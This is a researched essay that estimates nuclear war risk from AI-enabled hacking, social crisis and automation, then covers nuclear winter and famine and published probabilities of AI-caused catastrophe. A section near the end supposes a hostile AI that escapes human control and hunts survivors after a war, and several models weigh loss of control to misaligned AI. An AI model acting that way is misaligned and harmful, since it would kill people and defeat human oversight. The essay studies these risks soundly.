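The promises differ in scope. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The Trump administration reaffirmed a similar position in May 2026. The 2024 joint statement by Presidents Biden and Xi covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia told this year's review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that human judgement plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces. Schwartz and Horowitz's January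 paper had listed Russia as a country without such a pledge.

The word "informing" matters because early warning and advice both inform a decision. The narrower wording would allow machines to do everything except give the final approval. The Soviet version of Perimeter might even satisfy it, since an officer in a bunker would still have to launch. None of the promises addresses better sensors or preventive war, and a hacker can still deceive a person in the loop.

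Governments have not agreed on what human control means. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), identifies the lack of shared definitions as an obstacle. Russia objects to the phrase "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law does not clearly define it. The Arms Control Association says that there are no agreed limits on AI tools in nuclear operations, and that the major nuclear states are not discussing how to enforce the principle of human control.

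Checking compliance would be difficult even with a clear definition. Fujimoto and Benz recall that inspectors under a 1987 treaty could measure the neutrons from a Soviet missile's warheads to tell whether it was a banned missile or a permitted one that looked identical. Inspectors have no comparable test for what AI software will do. The promises are still worth having, because a government that broke one would have to hide the violation from its own officials as well as its rivals.

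### How AI could lower the risk

Each dangerous use of AI has a helpful counterpart. SIPRI accepts that AI can improve strategic warning even as it creates new vulnerabilities. Schwartz and Horowitz note that a country could use AI to search its own command systems for weaknesses, and Scharre and Depp report that the Pentagon is already working on AI for NC3 cybersecurity. Rendall and colleagues suggest that very capable AI could help monitor arms control agreements and reduce wars caused by misjudgement.

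The most direct benefit would be to settle false alarms faster. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, model how long this takes. In their model, the chance that staff have not yet explained an alarm when leaders run out of time is:

P(unexplained) = e^(−w/y)

Here w is the time available and y is the average time it takes to explain an alarm. If leaders have ten minutes and an explanation takes five on average, about 14 per cent of alarms will be unexplained at the deadline. If AI halves the average to two and a half minutes, the share falls to about 2 per cent. If hackers interfere with the checks and the average rises to ten minutes, the share rises to about 37 per cent.

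More time to assess a warning helps for the same reason, and the United States and Russia could gain it without AI by keeping their missile submarines far from each other's coasts. Barrett and colleagues estimated that if both countries did so, the median yearly risk of a launch on a false alarm would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent.

Better warning systems help only if governments use the extra time to check the evidence. Governments could instead adopt a faster launch policy, or trust the system so much that they stop looking for errors. The benefit is most plausible for tools that help staff check a warning against independent data.

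### Estimates of nuclear war from all causes

The model by Barrett and colleagues also shows how ordinary nuclear risk can be estimated, though it covers only one pathway, a US or Russian launch in response to a false warning. It uses a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a disaster to the combinations of events that could cause it. The calculation involves the same multiplying and adding as in a pathway model.

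Barrett and colleagues took their alarm rates from US records for 1977 to 1983, when there were between 43 and 255 low-level alerts a year and, in some years, two serious ones. They assumed that leaders want confirmation from both satellites and radar in calm times but would accept one type of sensor in a crisis. They put the chance of a US–Russian crisis at around 2 per cent a year, with an upper limit of 6 per cent, based on one such crisis in fifty years, the Cuban missile crisis.

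The resulting mean risk is 2 per cent a year, and the median is 0.9 per cent. Ninety per cent of the model's results fall between 0.02 and 7 per cent. If leaders would believe a false alarm only during a crisis, the mean drops to 1 per cent. Crises therefore account for about half of the total risk, although on these assumptions they occupy only about one day in 600. That makes a day of crisis several hundred times as dangerous as an ordinary day. If social disorder doubled the time spent in crisis, the total risk would rise by about half.

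These figures are probably too high, because of how the model handles events that have never happened. If leaders have faced n serious alarms and never launched, the average estimate of the chance that they launch at the next one is 1 in (n + 2). After three alarms that is 1 in 5, and after thirty it is 1 in 32. The estimate starts high and falls only as more alarms pass without a launch. Barrett and colleagues accept that some inputs are likely to be overestimates, but add that the model leaves out many ways things could go wrong. One of them is hacking, which has no branch of its own.

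The long peace does not establish how likely such a war is. At 2 per cent a year, the chance of forty years without one is about 45 per cent, so neither outcome would be surprising. At 7 per cent a year, the chance is only about 6 per cent, so the long peace is evidence against the top of the range.

Baum, a co-author of that model, later tried to cover every cause of nuclear war. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) sets out 14 connected scenarios and compiles 60 historical incidents, including the Second World War. It defines nuclear war as an attack by one state on another with nuclear weapons, so an unauthorised launch by hackers would count only if it led to such a war. A false warning planted by hackers could fit under the model's category of mistakes by monitoring systems, though the summary diagram has no separate box for cyberattacks.

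They decided not to calculate a probability, because historians disagree about how close the incidents came to war. In some accounts of the Cuban missile crisis, for example, a Soviet submarine captain ordered a nuclear torpedo readied and another officer talked him out of it, while in others the crew never came close to firing.

Instead of using a model, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed nuclear policy experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about world events, in 2024. According to PR Newswire's *Will Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace*, more than 150 people contributed. The median expert gave a 5 per cent chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045, and the superforecasters gave 1 per cent. An article presented by the Belfer Center at Harvard gives the same expert figure.

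| Estimate | What it counts | Period | Result | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues | A US or Russian launch on a mistaken belief of attack | One year | Mean 2%, median 0.9% | No separate branch |
| Baum and colleagues | A nuclear attack by one state on another | Any | None given | Could fit under monitoring mistakes |
| Forecasting Research Institute survey | More than 10 million deaths from nuclear weapons | 2024 to 2045 | Experts 5%, superforecasters 1% | Included, since any cause counts |

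Spread evenly over 21 years, the experts' 5 per cent is about 0.24 per cent a year and the superforecasters' 1 per cent is about 0.05 per cent. The median from Barrett and colleagues is almost four times the experts' annual figure and nearly twenty times the superforecasters', even though it covers only one cause and two countries. Some of the gap may come from launches that would kill fewer than 10 million people. The survey is probably the better guide to the present, since the model relies on alarm records more than forty years old. But nobody, including the superforecasters, has a track record of predicting nuclear wars.

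The survey's 5 per cent estimate already includes wars that begin with hacking or social disorder, so adding a separate figure for those routes would count them twice. Someone who accepts the estimate also cannot give hacking a higher chance than that of causing a war that large by 2045. But 10 million deaths is only about 0.1 per cent of humanity, far below the usual threshold for a global catastrophe. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes a pilot study that asked forecasters and experts about nuclear use and the escalation that might follow.

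### The routes side by side

The table below compares the routes up to the first nuclear launch. The step counts for hacking and social crisis follow the earlier diagram, and the other routes are divided into similar steps. Splitting or merging steps would change the counts, so a difference of one means little. A route with few steps can still be unlikely if its first step is rare.

The routes also overlap. Sabotage of a rival's AI project would probably begin with hacking, and an AI adviser matters most when a social crisis or a war has already put leaders under pressure. The evidence is strongest for ordinary false alarms and escalation from conventional war. Much of the evidence for the hacking route comes from those false alarms, but that route also requires an attacker who can break in. The case for social crisis is weaker because it is so uncertain whether disorder at home leads to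 war abroad.

| Route | Steps to first launch | Historical precedent | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled hacking of nuclear command | 5 | False alarms from faults; no publicly confirmed attack on a nuclear command system | Moderate for AI's help to hackers, weak for a launch |
| AI-driven social crisis or false information | 4 | Hoaxes that briefly raised tension, but no launch | Moderate for deceived officials, weak for disorder leading to war |
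| Sensors that expose hidden missiles | 4 | Cold War tracking of submarines, without war | Mostly theory; secret data on what sensors can do |
| Automated warning or launch | 3 | Perimeter, with a person making the final decision | Good on past false alarms, weak on whether states will automate launch |
| AI advisers that favour escalation | 4 | None known in a nuclear crisis | Many experiments with models, few with the officials they would advise |
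| War to stop a rival's AI lead | 4 | Strikes on nuclear programmes in states without nuclear weapons | Weak; mostly theory and analogy |
| False warning without AI | 3 | Several false alarms, all caught | Good on alarms, poor on how leaders would respond |
| Escalation from conventional war without AI | 3 | Nuclear use in 1945 against a state without such weapons; India and Pakistan fought in 1999 without it | The best of these, but from few cases |

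## From nuclear war to human extinction

The routes compared above all stop at the first launch, so they belong in a model of human extinction only if a nuclear war could leave nobody alive. RAND thought some people would most likely survive. In *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) also considers nuclear war unlikely to cause extinction directly.

The explosions would kill people in and around the targets. Most of the danger to everyone else comes from nuclear winter, because soot in the sky could ruin harvests for years. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a US National Academies report requested by Congress, assesses the research on each step from weapons to famine. It concludes that the fires and the human response are among the least certain steps. Scientists understand the changes in climate between those two steps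 much better.

### How many weapons, and what they hit

ÓhÉigeartaigh cites counts of about 12,500 warheads worldwide in 2023, down from more than 70,000 in the 1980s. Russia had about 5,900 and the United States about 5,200. Many of these are retired or in storage, and each of the two countries keeps roughly 1,700 on missiles or at bomber bases. India and Pakistan have fewer than 200 each.

The National Academies committee proposed four scenarios for future studies to simulate: 2,000 warheads between major powers, 400 in a more limited exchange, 150 between regional powers, and a single explosion. It assumed that each side would fire about half its stockpile and keep the rest to deter other countries. The committee ran no simulations and did not estimate deaths.

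How much burns depends on the targets as much as on the number of warheads. A dense city contains far more fuel for a fire than the wheat fields around a missile silo. A war that began with a false warning might open with strikes on missile fields, but ports, airfields and command centres are often in or near cities.

### From a burning city to the stratosphere

The flash from a nuclear explosion ignites materials kilometres away. The blast starts more fires by wrecking buildings, but it can also blow out flames or bury fuel under rubble. If enough fires merge, they form a firestorm, in which a single column of hot air draws in wind from all sides and nearly everything inside burns. Hiroshima had a firestorm in 1945. The fire at Nagasaki burned only about a quarter as much area, perhaps because hills blocked some of the flash and there was less to burn.

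The effect on the climate depends on how high the soot rises. Rain and other processes remove most soot from the lower atmosphere in about a week. The stratosphere, which begins about 7 to 20 kilometres up depending on latitude, has almost no rain, so soot can stay there for years. Soot also absorbs sunlight and warms the surrounding air, which lifts the soot higher. The National Academies report notes that smoke from Australian wildfires rose from 14 to 30 kilometres in early 2020.

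Researchers disagree mainly about how much soot would reach the stratosphere. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020) compares the two main groups. One, from Rutgers University, the University of Colorado and the National Center for Atmospheric Research, expects severe global cooling even from a regional war. The other, at the US nuclear weapons laboratory Los Alamos, expects much less cooling. The groups make different assumptions about the soot and the kind of fire that would produce it.

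*Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner et al., 2018) reports a Los Alamos team's simulations of a war in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty 15-kiloton weapons, about the size of the Hiroshima bomb. The fires produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where weather soon removed it. No simulation produced a nuclear winter. When the team instead placed 5 million tonnes of soot in the upper part of the lower atmosphere, their climate model gave results similar to those of earlier studies. The team therefore disagrees with earlier researchers far more about how much soot fires lift high into the atmosphere than about how that soot affects the climate.

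Some of the Los Alamos modelling choices favour a low plume. The fire model used an area around a country club in Atlanta, which has much less to burn than a dense South Asian city centre, and it assumed dry, stable air. Moisture can lift a plume by several kilometres, because water vapour releases heat as it condenses. But many studies that predict severe cooling assume the disputed point, that the soot starts high up.

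*Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Wagman et al., 2020) simulated fires with different amounts of fuel. With 1 gram burned per square centimetre, the soot soon washed out of the atmosphere and had no effect on average global climate. With 16 grams, and a hundred fires burning at once on the scale of the great urban firestorms of the past, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface. The effect lasted about four years, compared with eight to fifteen in earlier simulations.

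Politics may influence these results. Ross (2025) observes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that university and civilian scientists mostly find severe effects, while scientists at the weapons laboratories mostly dispute them. Ross argues that the laboratories have an interest in keeping the threat of a nuclear first strike credible, which it would not be if the smoke also caused famine in the attacking country. Wagman and colleagues are a partial exception, since they work at Livermore, another weapons laboratory, and found that soot can reach the stratosphere. A United Nations panel is due to publish an assessment in 2027.

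The Los Alamos result offers little reassurance about a US–Russian war because it covers only a hundred small weapons. American and Russian warheads are typically at least several times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and larger, hotter fires send smoke higher.

### How much the world would cool

Models differ on how long soot stays in the atmosphere, even when they start with the same amount at the same height. For 5 million tonnes, the National Academies report gives a range of two or three years to about eight for the soot to fall to 37 per cent of its original amount. After five years, roughly 14 per cent would remain if that fall takes two and a half years, and 54 per cent if it takes eight.

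When the sky is already dark, each extra tonne of soot blocks less additional sunlight, so cooling grows more slowly than the amount of soot. In smaller wars, cooling can grow faster than the amount of soot. In *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war*, Cheung, Kushner and colleagues (2025) simulated 12 to 24 million tonnes of soot over the United States and Russia. Doubling the soot over that range more than tripled the cooling in years six to fifteen, from about 0.2 to 0.6°C, because thicker soot heats up more and rises higher.

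In the 12-million-tonne case, the world's surface was slightly warmer than normal in the first northern summer, before the long cooling began. That result is tentative because the model represents the stratosphere coarsely, and a reviewer questioned whether some of the main findings are robust.

According to the University of Exeter's *Nuclear war at Ukraine–Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption*, even a small nuclear war there could cause years of severe climate disruption and spread fallout across much of the world. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that if a war produced 5 million tonnes of soot, the extra ultraviolet light from ozone damage would cause up to 75,000 skin cancer deaths over the following century. That is far fewer than famine could kill, but nobody has yet worked out how much the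 same light would damage crops.

### From lost harvests to deaths

The famine estimate that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites comes from Xia and colleagues (2022), who belong to the group that expects severe cooling. They modelled crops and fisheries under six amounts of soot. The wars in the table are only examples, because other wars could produce the same amounts of soot.

| Soot in stratosphere (million tonnes) | Example war | Direct deaths | People without food after two years | Share of population |
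|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | India–Pakistan, 100 weapons of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
| 16 | India–Pakistan, 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million | 14% |
| 27 | India–Pakistan, 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion | 21% |
| 37 | India–Pakistan, 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion | 31% |
| 47 | India–Pakistan, 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 37% |
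| 150 | United States and allies against Russia, with China also hit, 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 80% |

In the smallest case, crop calories fall by 7 per cent over the first five years, more than in any year since United Nations records began in 1961. In the largest, farmland cools by up to 15°C and crop calories fall by about 90 per cent in the third and fourth years. For comparison, the whole world was about 5°C colder during the last ice age. Fishing more could not fill the gap, because wild sea fish provide only a tiny share of the world's calories.

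The famine figures assume that countries stop trading food, use up their stores in the first year and give people half the grain that now feeds animals. Each country then feeds as many people as it can at 1,911 calories a day, and the rest get nothing. Under these assumptions, a regional war that produces 16 million tonnes of soot would kill more than 10 per cent of humanity, the common threshold for a global catastrophe.

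If people wasted nothing, ate all the feed grain and divided food evenly across the world, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot, so the 2.5 billion deaths in that case would depend on what governments and traders did. In the case with the most soot, sharing could not prevent mass starvation, because the world's food supply would fall by more than 70 per cent.

Xia and colleagues make other assumptions that lower their estimate of deaths. They leave out fallout, ultraviolet damage to crops, and shortages of fuel and fertiliser, and they stop counting after the second year, when harvests in the largest case have not yet recovered. They also make assumptions that raise the estimate, since they do not subtract the people the bombs have already killed and do not allow for new crops or unusual foods.

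The largest case is also more extreme than its frequent use suggests, with more than twice as many warheads as the National Academies' largest scenario. Most studies of a full-scale war assume 150 million tonnes of soot, but Cheung and colleagues note that an earlier estimate for a war between NATO and the Soviet bloc ranged from 20 to 290 million. The 5 billion deaths are better read as a possible outcome of a very large war on cities than as the expected outcome of any US–Russian war.

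### Why billions of deaths need not mean extinction

In the largest case, about 1.4 billion people would still have food after two years. Extinction would require nearly all of them to die too, since according to Vermeer even a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

Survivors in different regions would also face very different conditions. All of the National Academies' scenarios place the explosions in the Northern Hemisphere. Soot takes about two years to peak over much of the Southern Hemisphere, and the ocean keeps coasts and islands from cooling as fast as continental interiors. Xia and colleagues found that Australia could still feed its people in the largest case, because its wheat yields would fall only slightly or even rise. New Zealand would also suffer less than most countries.

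In *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sunlight-reducing catastrophes* (2022), Boyd and Wilson compared island countries and found that Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu were among those most likely to keep producing enough food. These countries would still face problems, such as Australia's dependence on imports for most of its fuel and the many refugees from Asia that Xia and colleagues expect. But disorder in a refuge would have to kill nearly everyone there to turn a global catastrophe into extinction.

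Radiation would not reach all of these people either. Fallout radiation drops to about a tenth of its first-hour level after seven hours and a hundredth after two days. Some areas would stay dangerous for much longer, but the main effect on people far from the explosions would be a higher risk of cancer.

Survivors could also produce food that needs little sunlight or tolerates cold, such as mushrooms, seaweed, sugar made from wood, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. Jehn and colleagues estimated in *Seaweed as a resilient food solution after a nuclear war* (2024) that seaweed farms could supply the equivalent of 45 per cent of human food demand within about 9 to 14 months, counting animal feed and biofuel as well as food. The farms would require ships, rope and cooperation, which a war might destroy. Such foods may not be ready in time to save billions of people, but keeping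 a few million alive would take much smaller amounts.

### Whether a collapse could become permanent

A war with many survivors could still be an existential catastrophe if civilisation never recovered. Industrialising again could be harder because people have already used much of the coal and metal ore that lay close to the surface, which earlier societies relied on. Survivors could also lose the skills and supply chains that modern industry needs, or fall under governments that kept them poor and fought further wars. The cold could also outlast the soot. The National Academies report cites work suggesting that a very large injection of soot could effectively start an ice age lasting a century or more.

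There are good replies to most of these doubts about recovery. Ruined cities would contain huge amounts of refined metal. Books would survive in thousands of places. Countries such as Australia and New Zealand might keep their power stations and universities. The philosopher William MacAskill argued in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that humanity would probably recover even if nearly everyone died, though he worried about using up the coal a second industrial revolution might need.

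A weakened population might also be wiped out by the next disaster. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives the example of a world too damaged by war to divert an asteroid. The danger from natural disasters appears small. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that natural hazards carry an extinction risk below 1 in 870,000 a year, based on how long humans and their close relatives have survived. At that rate, a recovery lasting 1,000 years would add a risk of at most about 1 in 900. The estimate may not apply to a society that has forgotten how to live without modern supplies. Still, new weapons and engineered diseases are a better reason for concern than asteroids.

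No civilisation has collapsed worldwide and then recovered, so nobody can check these arguments against a close precedent. Permanent collapse seems more likely than the prompt death of every survivor, because it requires only that recovery fails. A modeller who wants to estimate the risk of existential catastrophe should include a separate term for permanent collapse.

### Published estimates of extinction after a nuclear war

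There are few direct estimates of the chance that a full-scale nuclear war would cause human extinction. Some surveys asked separately for the chances of a nuclear catastrophe and of extinction through nuclear war, so dividing the second by the first gives a rough substitute. Sandberg and Bostrom surveyed participants at an Oxford conference for their *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008). The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed superforecasters and nuclear specialists in a 2022 tournament, described in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). The table shows median answers for the period to 2100.

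| Group | Nuclear catastrophe | Extinction through nuclear war | Extinction divided by catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference, 2008 | 10% (at least a billion deaths) | 1% | 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 4% (more than a tenth of humanity dies) | 0.074% | About 2% |
| Nuclear specialists, 2022 | 8% (more than a tenth of humanity dies) | 0.55% | About 7% |

The last column is approximate because the median answers to the two questions may have come from different people. It is also conditional on a war that has killed at least a billion people or a tenth of humanity, so the chance of extinction given any use of nuclear weapons would be lower.

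These answers are judgements, and research on famine and climate does not cover how the last few million people would die. People also struggle to choose between probabilities such as 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 when they have no experience of either. For extinction through war and nuclear winter alone, the superforecasters' 2 per cent is easier to defend than the conference's 10 per cent, and a much lower figure would also be reasonable.

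In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 over the next century. That figure covers permanent collapse as well as extinction and allows for the chance that no nuclear war happens, so it is not an estimate of the chance of extinction given a nuclear war. Ord offered his numbers as order-of-magnitude estimates, and ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks it reasonable to regard them as partly guesswork.

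### A combined attack, or an AI that stays active

People who survived a nuclear war would do so largely because they were distant and isolated, and a second threat could remove that protection. If a fifth of humanity survived the war and an engineered disease then killed 99 per cent of the survivors, about 16 million people would remain, assuming the two threats acted independently.

Nuclear war and a deliberately released disease would probably not cause human extinction together. War would destroy the hospitals and laboratories needed to fight the disease, and hunger would weaken its victims. But war would also stop most flights and shipping, which might keep the disease from reaching islands. Whoever released it could get around this by spreading it in many places before the war. ÓhÉigeartaigh still thinks extinction would be very hard to cause, even with several threats combined.

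An AI that stayed active and tried to kill the survivors would be more dangerous than famine, because it could search for them and adapt when they hid. It could also continue for decades, whereas famine stops killing once the remaining people have enough food. However, a nuclear war might destroy the power supply and spare parts the AI would need, which would give it a reason to avoid war if it aimed to keep operating.

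The two cases have to stay apart in a calculation. Let H mean that a hostile AI is able to keep operating after the war:

P(extinction given war) = P(H given war) × P(extinction given war and H) + P(no H given war) × P(extinction given war and no H)

Suppose, for illustration, that 1 war in 100 involves a hostile AI, that the AI then kills everyone half the time, and that 1 in 1,000 of the other wars ends in extinction. The chance that a war ends in extinction is then about 0.6 per cent, and more than four-fifths of that chance comes from the wars with a hostile AI.

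"AI causes a nuclear war" is a different claim from "AI kills everyone after a nuclear war". AI could cause a nuclear war through a hacker, a faulty intelligence report or a frightened president, even if no AI had goals of its own. For an AI to kill everyone afterwards, people would have to lose control of it, and it would need a lasting aim that their survival would obstruct and the means to pursue that aim in a ruined world. If the AI could have killed everyone without the war, the war did not cause the extinction, and a modeller should count that risk under loss of control.

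## The weights that models and surveys give this path

No one appears to have published a probability for human extinction through AI-enabled hacking, social crisis and nuclear war. Published figures cover wider categories, such as war made worse by AI, or nuclear war from any cause. People in the AI industry mostly quote a single number, "p(doom)", their best guess at the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. A p(doom) also combines every route to disaster, so nobody can work out the probability of one route from it.

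### From a forecast of catastrophe to 26 per cent

*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* (2023), an entry in an essay contest held by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, is one of the few attempts to divide up such a total. It argues that catastrophes in which people keep control of AI deserve about as much attention as those in which they lose it. It assumes that by 2070 someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do all economically valuable mental work as well as a human professional.

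Two of their three starting figures came from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (2018) covers a fall of that size within any five years, and the combined forecast in May 2023 was 38 per cent. On a question in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series*, the forecast was a 46 per cent chance that an AI failure would be the cause if such a catastrophe happened. The third figure, a 65 per cent chance of AGI by 2070, came from the researcher Ajeya Cotra's work on when advanced AI will arrive.

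38% × 46% ≈ 17% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100

17% ÷ 65% ≈ 26% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, given AGI by 2070

The division is correct only if every AI catastrophe happens in a world that has AGI by 2070. That is a poor assumption for the hacking path, because AI models that fall short of AGI already find serious software flaws. If a fifth of the 17 per cent came from worlds without AGI by 2070, the result would be about 21 per cent.

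### Splitting the total by scenario

The modellers then built a tree with four branching points: how fiercely companies and states compete, whether AI improves quickly or slowly, whether one AGI dominates or several coexist, and whether the AI is misaligned, meaning that it tries to do things its operator does not want. This produces 16 kinds of catastrophe. The weight of each is the product of the probabilities along its branches. For example, they gave intense competition 60 per cent, fast improvement 50 per cent, several AGIs 40 per cent and misalignment 80 per cent, each conditional on the ones before:

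0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.10

This kind therefore makes up about a tenth of all AI catastrophes in the model. For each kind, the modellers estimated how often people would have lost control of the AI. Their highest estimate was 70 per cent, for the example above. They estimated 1 per cent for catastrophes with mild competition, slow improvement and a single well-aligned AGI.

They also estimated how often humanity would never recover. Their figures go up to 80 per cent after a loss of control, and range from 20 to 55 per cent in other catastrophes. Adding up all 16 kinds gives these totals:

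| Outcome, given AGI by 2070 | Through loss of control | Without loss of control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe | 5.7% | 6.0% | 11.7% |
| Catastrophe with recovery | 3.3% | 10.9% | 14.3% |
| Any AI catastrophe | 9.1% | 16.9% | 26.0% |

In the model, catastrophes without loss of control are almost twice as common as those with it, but humanity recovers from more of them, so the two kinds carry about the same existential risk. This is the modellers' main finding, and it depends entirely on their own judgements about the tree, because the Metaculus forecasts affect only the total.

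### No separate number for nuclear war

The 6.0 per cent includes nuclear wars and engineered pandemics that AI makes more likely. It also includes lasting dictatorship, the misuse of AI propaganda and a future locked into poor values. The modellers do not divide the figure among these.

The only numbers they give for nuclear war come from Rodriguez (2019), who estimated a 0.38 per cent yearly chance of a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia, and an 11 per cent chance that such an exchange causes a severe nuclear winter. They expect AGI to raise these probabilities considerably, but do not say by how much.

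Rodriguez's figures give a rough idea of how much of the 6.0 per cent could be nuclear. Multiplied together, they put the chance of a nuclear winter at about 0.04 per cent a year, or 3 per cent by 2100. If humanity failed to recover from a fifth of these winters, the lowest failure rate in the model, the existential risk would be about 0.6 per cent without AI. For AI-caused nuclear wars to make up half of the 6.0 per cent, AI would have to make wars that cause nuclear winter about six times as common. The increase would have to be larger if recovery is more likely than the modellers assumed, as the evidence on food and refuges suggests.

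The model leaves out the hacking branch. A commenter objected that the analysis ignored AI's effect on cybersecurity, and one of the modellers replied that they did not think they had considered it. The same modeller thought they should have spoken to at least a few researchers instead of relying so heavily on published work. The model includes part of the social-crisis branch, a loss of trust in information that makes it harder for people to act together, but does not assign it a number either.

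The modellers recommended research into preventing AI-exacerbated nuclear war, for example by moving away from launch on warning. That may be good advice, but the 6.0 per cent is weak support for it because nobody knows how much of that figure comes from nuclear war.

### How much the answer depends on the inputs

The modellers used a single number for each input and acknowledged that they therefore could not calculate a range. The range would be wide. In 2025 the Metaculus forecast for the fall in population was 35 per cent, with a spread among forecasters of 15 to 67 per cent. Raising that input from 15 to 67 per cent would more than quadruple every figure in the model.

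Metaculus users' estimate of the chance that AI would be the cause changed more, falling from 46 per cent to 25 per cent by June 2026. Using the newer values roughly halves the model's results.

The modellers also combined forecasts from different groups of people. As a commenter on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* points out, Metaculus forecasts on related questions can be inconsistent because different users answer each one. That post, by the creator of the Ragnarök series, gives Metaculus forecasts weighted towards users with good track records. In September 2023 the weighted forecast for an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 6.2 per cent, about a third of the 17 per cent that the modellers had calculated from Metaculus four months earlier.

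The table keeps the 65 per cent and the scenario tree unchanged and varies only the forecast of an AI catastrophe.

| Source of the forecast | AI catastrophe by 2100 | Given AGI by 2070 | Existential, through loss of control | Existential, without loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model, May 2023 (38% × 46%) | 17% | 26% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| Weighted by track record, September 2023 | 6.2% | 9.5% | 2.1% | 2.2% |
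| Newer values, 2025 and 2026 (35% × 25%) | 8.8% | 13% | 3.0% | 3.1% |

A higher chance of AGI by 2070 would lower the results further, because the model holds the overall chance of an AI catastrophe fixed and divides it by the chance of AGI. If the chance of AGI were 90 per cent, the 13 per cent in the last row would fall to just under 10 per cent. This doesn't mean that faster AI progress makes the world safer.

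The modellers checked their total of 11.7 per cent against another Metaculus forecast, which gave a 68 per cent chance that an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95 per cent of humanity. Multiplying this by 17 per cent gives 12 per cent, but only the modellers' total is conditional on AGI by 2070. With the same condition, the Metaculus figure would be about 18 per cent. The 68 per cent forecast has since fallen, to 30 per cent in a 2025 reading.

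Long-range questions on Metaculus also give forecasters little reward for accuracy beyond their own wish to be right. One user joked that the best strategy on the extinction question is to give the lowest possible probability, since nobody will be around to collect points if extinction happens. Others doubted that this would influence many people, because few users expect to be alive in 2100 to collect points anyway.

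### Surveys that asked about war and weapons

Unlike the scenario model, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) asked about war directly. Of the 135 AI safety and governance researchers contacted in August 2020, 75 replied. The survey asked them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to give a probability to each of five scenarios and to "other".

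Three of the scenarios involve misaligned AI: a single hostile superintelligence, many AIs that seek influence, and AIs that pursue easily measured goals instead of what people want. The fourth is deliberate misuse of AI. The fifth is a war between humans who deliberately use nuclear, AI-enabled or other weapons. This war would not have become an existential catastrophe without developments in AI.

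The median answer was between 10 and 12.5 per cent for each of the five scenarios and 20 per cent for "other". War therefore got about as much weight as the superintelligence scenario, which researchers had studied far more. Medians do not have to add up to 100 per cent, so these are not exact shares of the risk. For example, the median for the three misaligned-AI scenarios combined was 50 per cent, although their separate medians add up to less than 40.

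Respondents disagreed widely and had little confidence in their answers. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70 per cent or more, while almost everyone gave at least one scenario 10 per cent or less. The median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (random answers) to 6 (as certain as about the odds of a fair die).

The weight for war is also conditional on an AI catastrophe. A 10 per cent weight would make the risk from war 1 per cent if the chance of such a catastrophe were 10 per cent, and 0.1 per cent if the chance were 1 per cent. Nuclear war would be only part of that risk, since the scenario covers every kind of weapon.

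One reader noticed that the survey's definition of an AI catastrophe might include a nuclear war that AI had no part in starting, if a well-aligned AGI could have prevented it. An organiser replied that they had meant to include such wars and should have said so. A respondent remembered being unsure whether to count them. The war figure may therefore combine wars caused by AI with wars that a well-aligned AGI could have prevented.

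A newer survey gives much higher numbers because it covers smaller disasters. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 AI experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer in several rounds and see each other's anonymous reasoning between rounds. Each expert rated the risks they knew about from a list of 24. The experts gave a 21 per cent chance that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments added no further safeguards, and a 12 per cent chance with practical, affordable safeguards.

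In this study, "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy, so a global ransomware outbreak could qualify without killing anyone. The category covers malware, bioweapons, autonomous weapons and nuclear weapons, and the experts did not estimate how much of the 21 per cent was nuclear.

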